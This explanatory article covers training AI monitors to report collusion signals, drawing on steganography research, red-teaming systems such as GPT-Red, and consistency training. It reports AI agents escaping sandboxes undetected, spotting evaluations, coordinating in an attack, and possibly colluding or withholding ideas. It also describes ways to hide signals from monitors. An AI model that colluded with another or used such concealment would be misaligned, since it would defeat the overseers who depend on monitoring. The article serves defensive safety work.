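# Training AI Monitors to Report Collusion Signals Found by Red Teams

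## What collusion signals are and why a monitor might act on them

Training AI monitors to report collusion signals is a proposed safeguard for settings in which one AI model, the monitor, checks another's work. The monitor might cooperate with the other model by approving bad work that contains a signal, such as an unusual word or a particular layout. Under the proposal, a red team of people or models acting for the developer invents such signals, and the developer trains the monitor to report any input that contains one.

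The policy is the model that does the task, and the monitor is the model that reads the policy's output and approves or flags it. For example, a policy might write a change to a bank's payment software, and a monitor would read it before it went live. If the monitor flags the change, the system blocks it or passes it to a person.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), good monitoring catches mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The monitor is often a very capable model itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other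 writes while planning.

A subtle flaw in a long piece of code can take nearly as much skill to find as to plant, so a weak monitor misses it. The strongest model a developer can easily use is usually its own, and using it avoids sending confidential code to a competitor. The monitor therefore often comes from the same family as the policy, and may be a second copy of the same model. But a developer that does not trust the policy has little reason to trust a copy of it, so researchers call this arrangement untrusted monitoring.

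### Monitoring at the end of 2026

The pressure to use strong monitors is growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a researcher tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up once the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

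In another experiment, the models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

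These results measure evasion, and nothing in the sandbox result suggests that the monitor was cooperating. A better monitor might have caught more. The result on unwritten working may matter more for collusion, because a monitor that can do that much without writing could also recognise a signal and decide to act on it without showing this in its written reasoning. Although this is an inference from mathematics problems to a quite different task, it is a reason not to rely on a monitor's written reasoning to find out whether it colludes. Tests have a related problem, because a monitor that can spot a test could report signals there and act on them elsewhere. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test.

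### Collusion, and what makes it pay

Collusion here means that the monitor recognises misbehaviour by the policy and approves it anyway. A monitor that fails to notice a flaw is weak, and more training at finding flaws may fix this. The two cases look the same from outside because the monitor approves bad work in both.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) defines collusion more broadly, as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. The paper introduced the term "secret collusion" for coordination through hidden channels that look like innocent communication.

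They also give a short argument for why secrecy pays. Let J be everything an agent's training rewards, and split it into a main goal g and a set of conditions h on how the agent may reach that goal, so that J = g + h. The argument needs two assumptions:

- Collusion serves the main goal better than honest work, whether or not it is secret: g(secret) = g(open) > g(honest).
- The agents pay a penalty only for open collusion, because only open collusion comes to light: h(secret) = h(honest) > h(open).

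Adding the terms gives J(secret) > J(honest) and J(secret) > J(open). Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion. That follows only if the penalty is larger than the gain, but secret collusion ranks first either way.

The second assumption, that secret collusion never comes to light, is the one a developer can undermine. If collusion is discovered with probability p, the penalty is c and the gain is d, then secret collusion is worthwhile only while d is greater than p × c. A monitor that reliably reports signals raises p. Collusion does not require an intention to deceive, as Motwani and colleagues stress, since optimisation towards a badly specified objective can be enough. For instance, a developer that rewarded the policy and monitor together for the number of tasks they complete would be rewarding both for letting bad work pass.

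### Three routes to collusion

A policy and its monitor may have agreed on a signal in advance. To communicate through a hidden channel, they must share a set of possible messages, a rule for encoding a message in text and a rule for decoding it. If both already know a unique choice for each of these, they can communicate immediately. They could learn these choices in joint training or from earlier messages to each other.

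They may also arrive at a signal without having communicated. Two people who have to meet in a strange city, and have not agreed on a place, may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point, and Motwani and colleagues name it as one way for agents to settle on a code. The same researchers distinguish local knowledge, which is in a model's input, from global knowledge, which is in its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Two copies of one model have the same global knowledge, so a policy is well placed to guess which mark a copy of itself would take as a request for approval.

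Collusion may also happen without a signal. A monitor may be able to recognise text that it or a copy of it wrote, an ability called self-recognition, and judge work that reads like its own more leniently. It may also share the policy's aims and need no cue beyond the misbehaviour itself. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found one another on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they joined partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers".

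Training a monitor to report signals is most likely to work against signals that the models guess. The developer can ask the same model which signals it would use, so the red team's list will probably overlap with the policy's own ideas. Training is less likely to work against a signal agreed in advance, because the red team does not know the code, and a monitor trained on invented codes may not report one that nobody on the red team thought of. If the models collude without a signal, there is no signal to train the monitor to report. Rewording the policy's output may remove the style that self-recognition depends on, but a monitor that shares the policy's aims can recognise the misbehaviour in any wording.

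### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices it is there, whereas encryption makes a message unreadable without hiding that it exists. The standard illustration is Gustavus Simmons's 1984 prisoners' problem, retold in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden, Eve, who reads every letter and will stop the exchange and punish them if anything looks suspicious. So they hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

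In AI monitoring, the policy is Alice, and the developer appoints the monitor as warden. If the monitor colludes with the policy, it is Bob instead, and whoever checks the monitor becomes the honest warden. That may be a person or another model, or there may be nobody checking.

Christian Cachin gave the first information-theoretic definition of a secure hidden message in 1998. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a writer with something to hide produces it. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

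D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all texts x.

It is zero exactly when P and Q are the same, and Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure in that case. Every possible text is then just as likely to come from a writer hiding a message as from one writing ordinary text.

If a reader has only the text, any rule it uses for flagging can be described by a probability F(x) of flagging each text x. The rule flags innocent texts at the rate Σ F(x)P(x) and texts with a hidden message at the rate Σ F(x)Q(x). If P = Q, the two rates are equal, so a reader that flags 1% of innocent texts will also flag 1% of those that carry a message. This is no better than picking texts at random, and more computing power or training does not help. A weaker definition, from complexity theory, requires only that no reader with realistic computing power can tell the texts apart. Later researchers have proposed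 measuring hidden information by the decisions it lets a reader make, which the section on paraphrasing discusses.

Steganography with language models can be perfectly secure. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and ordinary software then picks one at random. A steganographic method instead picks the token using the secret message, which has been scrambled with a key so that it looks random. A receiver with the same model, prompt and key can recover the message from the text. Yan and colleagues list four recent methods that leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

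It is less clear how much this should worry a developer. The methods in the survey are programs that people run around a language model, whereas a policy acting alone would have to carry out the same steps itself. According to Motwani and colleagues, that requires a shared one-time pad (a random key that both sides hold and use once), an ability to simulate token probabilities, and an approximate solution to a demanding mathematical problem called minimum entropy coupling. In their tests, models showed only limited ability to do this, but GPT-4 did markedly better than earlier models, and the tests are now more than two years old. By contrast, altering an existing text requires only a shared alphabet and shared rules for writing and reading the mark. A colluding pair would presumably start with such alterations, which are also the signals that a red team can most easily imitate.

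The theorem also covers only readers without the key, and a colluding monitor must have the key to act on the signal. Training could in principle teach the monitor to report a signal that no outsider could find. But the red team cannot write training examples in a code whose key it lacks, so the monitor would have to generalize from reporting other signals to reporting a kind it never saw in training. A second, honest reader can also still find the flaw in the payment software without knowing about the signal, because hiding the signal does not hide the flaw.

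### Signal families

A signal family is a group of signals that work the same way. The first three rows below follow Yan and colleagues' division of methods that alter an existing text. The fourth matters because much of what monitors read is code. The illustrations are deliberately too plain for anyone to use.

| Family | Where the mark sits | A harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Spacing, punctuation, arrangement on the page | A blank line before the last paragraph |
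| Word choice | Which of several near-synonyms appears | "Large" where "big" would do |
| Rewriting | The order and build of sentences | Conditions placed before the main clause every time |
| Code structure | Names, order and comments in a program | Functions in alphabetical order |
| Generated text | The statistical pattern of all the tokens together | No single feature that a reader could point to |

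According to the survey, methods that alter existing text have a serious drawback, because they carry little information and statistical tests can often detect them. The low capacity gives a defender little protection here, since a collusion signal has to convey only that the monitor should approve, which takes a single bit. Detectability helps more, but Yan and colleagues review 60 methods for detecting hidden messages in text and note that most have not yet been adapted to large language models, whereas most of the generative hiding methods can be.

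A mark also has to be rare in innocent work, or the monitor would approve outputs that have it by accident. Many programmers, for example, put their functions in alphabetical order. That also makes alphabetical order a hard signal for the defender to use, since a monitor that reports every alphabetical file would mostly report honest people.

### Training on invented signals

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed in 2024 that developers train monitors on synthetic attacks, and also paraphrase and redact what the monitors read. Paraphrasing means rewording the policy's output without changing its meaning. Redaction means deleting or standardising the parts that the monitor does not need, such as comments in code. Both are meant to destroy a signal before the monitor reads it, whereas the training is meant to change how the monitor responds to a signal it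 receives.

The training is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, usually in repeated rounds. The red team produces signals, the developer trains the monitor to report them, and the red team then looks for signals that the new version still fails to report. The monitor may learn to report only the signals it was trained on. To test for this, the developer keeps a whole family of signals out of training and uses it only for testing. For example, the monitor might train on signals in word choice and code structure, then be tested on signals in layout. Some researchers have also retrained monitors that already colluded. This requires a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it, because nobody knows beforehand whether an ordinary monitor colludes.

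A monitor's performance is described by its recall, the share of real cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent outputs it flags. Both are needed, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Suppose a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate reads 1,010 outputs, ten of which carry a signal. It will flag about eight of those ten and about ten of the 1,000 innocent outputs, so more than half of its reports will be wrong. If only one output in 10,000 carries a signal, the same monitor will raise about 125 false alarms for every true one.

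## Producing candidate signals with a red team

The red team supplies a long and varied list of candidate signals. Each signal needs a description, a way of adding it to an output, and preferably a short program that detects it. Ideas can come from people, research on steganography, models asked for suggestions, and models trained to attack. Each source misses some signals that another may find.

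### Sources of candidates

People are good at judging what would go unnoticed in a particular workplace. An engineer who reviews payment software every day knows which naming or layout habits would look odd there and which nobody would question. People may also think of whole classes of attack that a model overlooks, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) concede in *GPT-Red* about the trained red-team model described below. But human exercises take a lot of time to design and run, and they cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same model, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026). People also propose signals that a person would think of, while two copies of a model may settle on one that no person would.

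A survey by Yan and colleagues sorts 148 steganography methods into 17 detailed categories, which a red team can use as a checklist to find categories where it has no candidate signals. Most of these methods were designed to send messages of some length, so researchers have had little reason to list marks that are too crude to carry a sentence but good enough for a collusion signal's single bit. The survey is about natural language, so ideas about code structure have to come from elsewhere.

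The cheapest way to get candidate signals is to ask a model. A copy of the policy is probably the best model to ask about signals that two models would reach by guessing. Prompted models can also be competent attackers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when Wallace and colleagues asked it for a single attack that it could not test first.

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by generating varied goals in one step and attacks for each goal in another. A signal red team can do the same by asking a model for families of signals first and then, in separate requests, for marks within each family. A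 model asked for both at once tends to spend its whole answer on the first family it produces.

A model trained to attack learns from which attacks succeed, so it can find weaknesses that nobody described to it. It also learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring, and it tends to settle on a few methods that reliably score well.

### GPT-Red

The best-documented trained red team is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. It attacks with prompt injections rather than collusion signals. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow instructions it should not follow. An indirect injection is placed in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. A direct injection appears in the conversation itself and is meant to override the developer's instructions.

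OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. (Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.) The method is self-play, in which an attacker and the models it attacks, the defenders, train against each other. One round goes as follows:

1. The training system draws a task: a conversation, a set of files and one defender model.
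2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call (what a search or another program returns to the defender), and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender delete a directory. It also tells GPT-Red what a realistic attacker might know, for instance the user's last message.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. When it is satisfied it submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
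4. The system checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the attack in the chosen place and lets the defender carry on from there.
6. It computes the rewards. GPT-Red earns its reward by reaching the goal, and the defender by resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial runs in step 3 matter a good deal. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise one attack after each answer than when it made separate attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

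The check in step 4 is there to stop the attacker from cheating. GPT-Red may change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, because a real outsider might control one web page but not the search tool that returned it. Programs and language models enforce this rule, and sometimes also require the attack to fit the format of the tool's results or stay below a length limit. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the defender needs for its task. In separate exercises where the attacker tries to get forbidden advice, the system also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

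Wallace and colleagues assessed these checks by inspection and considered them highly effective. Some attacks still succeeded by exploiting ambiguities in the defender's instructions, which the attackers often targeted. In one case, the defender was told never to output symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which led the grading program to record a violation.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick works against all of them, so the attacker has to probe each defender for its weaknesses. To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight.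 Many failed to transfer, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor them. This is indirect evidence of variety, since an attacker with one narrow trick for each defender would produce a similar result. The researchers also saw strong variety when they read the attacks.

OpenAI reran scenarios from a 2025 public competition, using goals and settings that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. After practising in a simulation, it also manipulated a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effect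 outside the simulated tools.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. To see whether the resistance carried over, it kept back three kinds of material:

- the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, having trained on the weaker half;
- one whole dataset from each broad domain, such as web search;
- the entire domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with tools.

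GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. In a held-out exercise, GPT-Red made new attacks on the model in the scenarios of the 2025 competition, and fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition, as the one apparent success was a grading error. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had begun to refuse more requests.

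GPT-5.6 scored higher in the exercise, where it faced new attacks from the same attacker that had supplied its training data. It scored lower on attacks that OpenAI had selected for their strength and on tasks unlike those in training. A monitor's developer should likewise expect good results on fresh signals from the same red team and weaker results elsewhere. The held-out coding domain is a milder test than a held-out signal family, because it changes where an attack appears but not necessarily how it works. The human-written attacks came from another source, but their writers were targeting older models and had no chance to adapt.

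OpenAI keeps GPT-Red apart from the models it deploys so that outsiders cannot use the skills it has learned. A signal red team has another reason to keep its list of signals secret. If the list entered the training data of later models, a policy and monitor would both know the same marks, which could give them the shared knowledge they need to collude.

### Red-team models for unseen goals

Nobody trained GPT-Red to invent collusion signals, so a developer who used such a model for this would be giving it a new goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an attacker model handles goals it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on one set of goals and kept another set for testing. A much larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways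 of disguising the request, and a scoring guide. During training, a judge used the guide to score attacks, which earned 1 for success, 0 for failure and −0.2 for bad formatting.

On the training goals, attacks by the version that scored best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On unseen goals, that version succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% without training. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on unseen goals. Training therefore helped on unseen goals too, but the gain shrank from about 51 percentage points to between 8 and 17. On some unseen goals, success peaked after one pass through the training data and then fell, probably because the model was overfitting to the training goals.

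Two failures in this work are directly relevant to producing signals. On some unseen goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored zero because the goal's description had drifted while the larger model was expanding it into prompts, so the attacker was pursuing something the detector did not measure. A request for layout signals could drift into word choice in the same way, and the team would wrongly believe it had covered layout signals. The second failure occurred in early experiments that used a single goal and a fixed detection program as the source of reward. The attacks were simpler, and the model exploited the detector more often.

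Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also found that trained attackers carried over to unfamiliar goals and defenders. They warn against using a model without safety training as a shortcut to a good attacker. Such models did not automatically do well, because being willing to attack does not make a model skilled at finding a defender's weaknesses. Collusion signals require an even more unusual skill, which is predicting what another model will notice. The results on unseen goals are therefore a better guide than the 85% to what a developer should expect.

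### Testing whether a candidate works

A program can usually check whether an injection succeeded, for example by checking whether the defender deleted the directory. A signal, however, has an effect only if a reader acts on it, such as by taking a blank line before the last paragraph as a reason to approve. The red team therefore has to supply a reader before it can find out whether a candidate signal works.

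The acceptance test compares a reader that knows about the signal with one that does not. The team starts with a set of flawed outputs that a monitor ought to flag, and makes a second version of each that differs only in having the mark. It then sets up two copies of a model as monitors. One copy's instructions describe the mark and ask it to approve work that carries it. The other copy gets ordinary monitoring instructions. Both judge every output in both versions. Suppose they approve the following shares:

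| | Mark present | Mark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader told of the signal | 85% | 10% |
| Reader not told | 12% | 10% |

The strength of the signal is the effect of the mark on the reader that knows about it, minus its effect on the reader that does not:

(85 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 73 percentage points.

Both subtractions are necessary. A reader that has orders to help a partner may start to approve everything, and the column without the mark would reveal this. The reader that was not told guards against marks that persuade by themselves. A comment claiming that the security team has already checked the code might raise approval among all readers. That is manipulation, and a monitor should resist it, but it does not depend on any understanding between policy and monitor. (The section on paraphrasing gives a formula that turns the same comparison into an amount of usable hidden information.)

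The output must also stay sound. A marked program should pass the same tests as the unmarked one, and marked prose should keep its meaning. Otherwise a policy that has to deliver working results couldn't use the mark, and an ordinary monitor would flag the output as broken. The planted flaw must also survive, because if adding the mark repairs it, a reader that approves the output is right to do so.

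A signal can be good even when a model fails to read it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three models hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary-looking answers, using rules the researchers supplied. A model then tried to recover each message, and a separate program checked whether the message was in the text at all. In 168 cases, the model missed a message that was there. A red team that looked only at the model's attempt to recover the message would have discarded those texts as failures of the model that wrote them.

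Readers also differ widely in how many hidden messages they can recover. Given the same 158 texts, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts, which may have helped, though it was also the best reader of the other hidden patterns in the study. On a separate set of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57 when its instructions explained how to find the pattern, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 16 to 30. A red team should therefore try a candidate on several readers, with clear instructions, before rejecting it. One reader should be a copy of the policy, since a real monitor is most likely to resemble that one.

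A successful decoding can also mislead. Tailor and colleagues altered 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one character, and Gemini still returned the old message in 44 cases and the new one in four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was probably correcting an odd spelling to a more likely word, so its answers reflected which words were likely as much as what the text contained. This is another reason to include unmarked versions in the test, because a reader that relies on what is likely will treat them like the marked ones.

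A red team may ask for a signal from one family and get one that works through another. In 706 of the 7,200 texts, the program could reconstruct the message from word-choice patterns that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these texts. Some of the procedures for finding such patterns came from reading the texts afterwards, so the count is exploratory, but the same procedures found no matches in 1,500 texts that the researchers paired with unrelated messages. If the team later keeps a family out of training to test on it, a signal from that family with the wrong label would still end up in the training data. The program that checks for the mark should look for the feature the team intended, and the team can confirm the label by removing only that feature and seeing whether the reader's decision changes.

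*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports similar false successes at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where the team trains an attacker against the filters around the bank's language models. One exercise requires the attacker to slip a particular piece of personal data past a detector. An attack that leaves the data out can look successful because the detector finds nothing. In other cases, the judge credited an attack with breaking one policy when the reply had broken a different one or none. The system now gives no credit for evading the detector unless the required data is present, and it counts an empty reply or an unreadable score as no success. For signals, the equivalent false successes are an output that lacks the mark and an approval that the reader gave for some other reason.

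Chance can also make useless candidates appear to work. With 50 outputs in each of the four cells, the standard error of the combined difference can be as large as 14 percentage points, so an apparent effect of 20 points is weak evidence. A team that screens 1,000 useless candidates with a 5% error rate will accept about 50 of them. The team can avoid this with little extra work by testing every accepted candidate again on new outputs.

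Because the test tells the reader what to look for, a pass shows that a willing reader can use the candidate signal, but not that a policy would ever choose it. To find signals that two models might reach by guessing, a team could tell the reader only that a copy of itself wrote the text and may have left a sign. Few candidates would pass this version of the test, but those that did would deserve the most attention.

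### Coverage and loss of variety

A long list can still be narrow. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how an attacker narrows during training. An embedding model turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance between two such lists shows how different the attacks are. Let d(b, u) be the average distance between attacks on goal b after u updates. The share of variety that remains is

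ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0), summed over the goals b.

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as they were before training. In three runs of 24 updates each, the final values were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of goals on which the first attempt succeeded rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so a team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the loss of variety. An early check would also have missed it in two of the runs, where variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before it fell.

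In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by comparing a defender that kept learning with a frozen one. After 12 rounds of training, the attacker had kept 0.50 of its variety against the frozen defender and 0.89 against the learning defender. After 24 rounds, the figures were 0.52 and 0.55. Updating the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition was run only once.

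The more likely cause is that the reward counts only success. In all 72 updates that Tava examined from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so each update would favour a narrower set of attacks than the one before. Tava did not test this explanation by changing the reward. The explanation would fit OpenAI's experience with a single defender, and it suggests that continuing to train the monitor is not enough to keep the red team's attacks varied.

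How the team measures variety matters as much, because a word-based measure can miss repeated ideas. In the follow-up's runs with the learning defender, the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same goal fell by about half, from 0.211 to 0.109. By the end, between 83% and 88% of the training attacks began with the same four words. But a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within a few per cent of its starting value, because the attacker kept rewording one idea. Liu and colleagues remove near-duplicates with a fast text-similarity method. This is worthwhile, but such filters mostly catch repeated phrasing.

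Duplicates are even harder to recognize among signals. Replacing "big" with "large" and replacing "quick" with "fast" involve different words, but for most purposes they are the same signal. Comparing meanings doesn't help, because a good signal doesn't change the text's meaning. A better rule is to count two candidates as one if a simple detector built for one also detects the other.

It also helps to measure how evenly the list is spread across families. If p₁, p₂ and so on are each family's share of the list, then 1 / Σ pᵢ² is the number of equally common families that would be just as varied. A list with 90% word-choice signals and the rest spread over four other families scores only about 1.2, although it covers five. Variety within each family needs a separate measure. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of attack types became more even, from the equivalent of 2.5 types to 3.6, while attacks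 of the same type grew more alike.

Keeping an attacker's strategies varied is harder than measuring their variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent techniques meant to stop a model's choices from becoming too predictable during training, and neither solved the problem. Random word choice is evidently not enough to produce different strategies. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, which sometimes produced a better and more varied attacker and sometimes made training collapse. Their untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of their trained models, which is a reason to keep prompted models in the red team even when a trained one succeeds more often.

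Just as OpenAI used many defenders, a team can test each candidate signal on many readers and reward the attacker for finding signals that suit each one. Tailor and colleagues found large differences between readers, which suggests that this could draw out different signals. A team can also set a quota for each family of signals, so that a red-team model earns no reward for word swaps beyond the quota, but this works only for families that somebody has already named.

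To estimate how many families of signals are still missing, a team can compare lists that two groups drew up separately. If one group finds 12 families, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the standard estimate is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 families in all. The groups have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. Two language models trained on much the same text will tend to find the same families, and the extra overlap will make the combined list look more complete than it is. A second list drawn from people and the steganography literature is therefore better.

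### Red-team models that withhold ideas

If the policy is inclined to collude, a copy of it asked to propose signals may be too. The copy could offer plausible signals while withholding the ones it would really use, and the developer would then train the monitor on a list that lacks those signals.

The closest evidence is about models that hold back for more innocent reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that reasoning models with safety training often recognised that their task was adversarial and censored themselves. The researchers added a reward for the attacker's written reasoning that dropped to zero when this happened. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from an open model that had already been altered to refuse less. Neither remedy would necessarily work on a model that withholds ideas on purpose, because training can't reward a candidate signal that the model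 never offers. Reasoning that looks committed to the task would earn the full reward even if the model left something out of its answer.

Using red-team models from other developers, or older models that are less capable of strategy, reduces the risk. Their ideas may overlap less with the policy's, so they supplement the copy rather than replace it. Besides asking models what they would do, a team can watch what they do when they have a message to pass. Most of the unrequested patterns that Tailor and colleagues found came from a model that was simply trying to get its message across, and the researchers discovered some of them only by examining the texts afterwards. A model trying to hide its preferred signal could still perform badly in such an exercise, but its performance would be scored, and the developer can investigate when a capable model scores unexpectedly low.

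## Training the monitor to report signals

Once the red team has a list of signals that work, the developer can train the monitor to report that an output may contain a signal, to give the verdict it would have given without the signal, or to do both.

### Choosing the target

When the monitor reports a signal in the policy's output, the developer learns that the policy may be trying to collude, and a person can then look through the policy's earlier work. Reporting also makes collusion more likely to be discovered, and therefore less worthwhile. However, a monitor can report only the signals it recognises, and it may raise false alarms over innocent text that resembles one.

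Training a monitor to ignore signals is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not its prompt contains an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) tested two versions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trains the model to give the same response with the cue as without it, and the other trains it to produce the same activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads. Both versions made the model less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs or comply with disguised harmful requests, and matching responses worked better against the disguised requests.

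For a monitor, let V(x) be the probabilities it gives to flagging and approving an output x, and let s(x) be the same output with a signal added. A suitable loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

L = D(V(x) ‖ V(s(x)))

Suppose the monitor flags a flawed program with probability 0.9, but with probability only 0.15 when the program has the mark. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.15) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.85), which is about 1.40, and it falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal. The developer should hold V(x), the verdict on the unmarked program, fixed at its value before training, since the monitor could otherwise lower the loss by approving both versions.

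This loss doesn't require the developer to know whether the program is flawed, so any output can be used for training. But the loss is also zero for a monitor that approves everything, and it gives the developer no indication that the policy left a signal.

It is usually better to train the monitor to give two separate answers: a verdict on the work and a report on any signal. The verdict should depend only on the work, and the report only on the signal. The system can then block flawed code and send sound code with a suspicious mark to someone who investigates the policy. With a single alarm for both, that person would not know whether the monitor had found a flaw or a signal.

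Both kinds of training leave information about the red team's signals in the monitor's parameters. The developer should therefore guard the trained monitor as carefully as the list of those signals, and never build a new policy from the monitor.

### The four-cell data set

An output may or may not contain a signal, and the work may or may not be flawed. This gives four cells, each with its own correct answer:

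| | Flawed work | Sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Flag the work and report the signal | Approve the work and report the signal |
| No signal | Flag the work and report no signal | Approve the work and report no signal |

A developer can turn one sound program into four examples by planting a flaw in a copy and then adding the same mark to a copy of each version. The four examples cover every combination of sound or flawed and marked or unmarked, so 250 programs produce 1,000 examples. Because the mark is equally common in sound and flawed work, the monitor can't use the mark to predict a flaw or a flaw to predict the mark.

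If a cell is missing, a wrong rule can fit the rest of the data perfectly:

| Missing cell | Wrong rule for the verdict | Wrong rule for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, flawed work | Flag flaws only where there is no signal | Report signals only in sound work |
| Signal, sound work | Flag anything with a flaw or a signal | Report signals only in flawed work |
| No signal, flawed work | Flag flaws only where there is a signal | Report a signal wherever there is a flaw or a signal |
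| No signal, sound work | Flag everything except sound work with a signal | Report a signal in everything except flawed work without one |

Leaving out flawed work with a signal is the most dangerous mistake, because a monitor that flags flaws only when there is no signal is colluding. A developer could easily make this mistake by adding signals to ordinary outputs, which take little effort to collect and are mostly sound, and taking flawed examples from an older collection that has no signals. Training would then reward the monitor for treating the signal as a reason to approve.

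If the training data contains no examples of sound work that carries a signal, the monitor may learn to report signals only when it also finds a flaw. The developer would then lose an early warning, since a policy might try out a signal on harmless work first.

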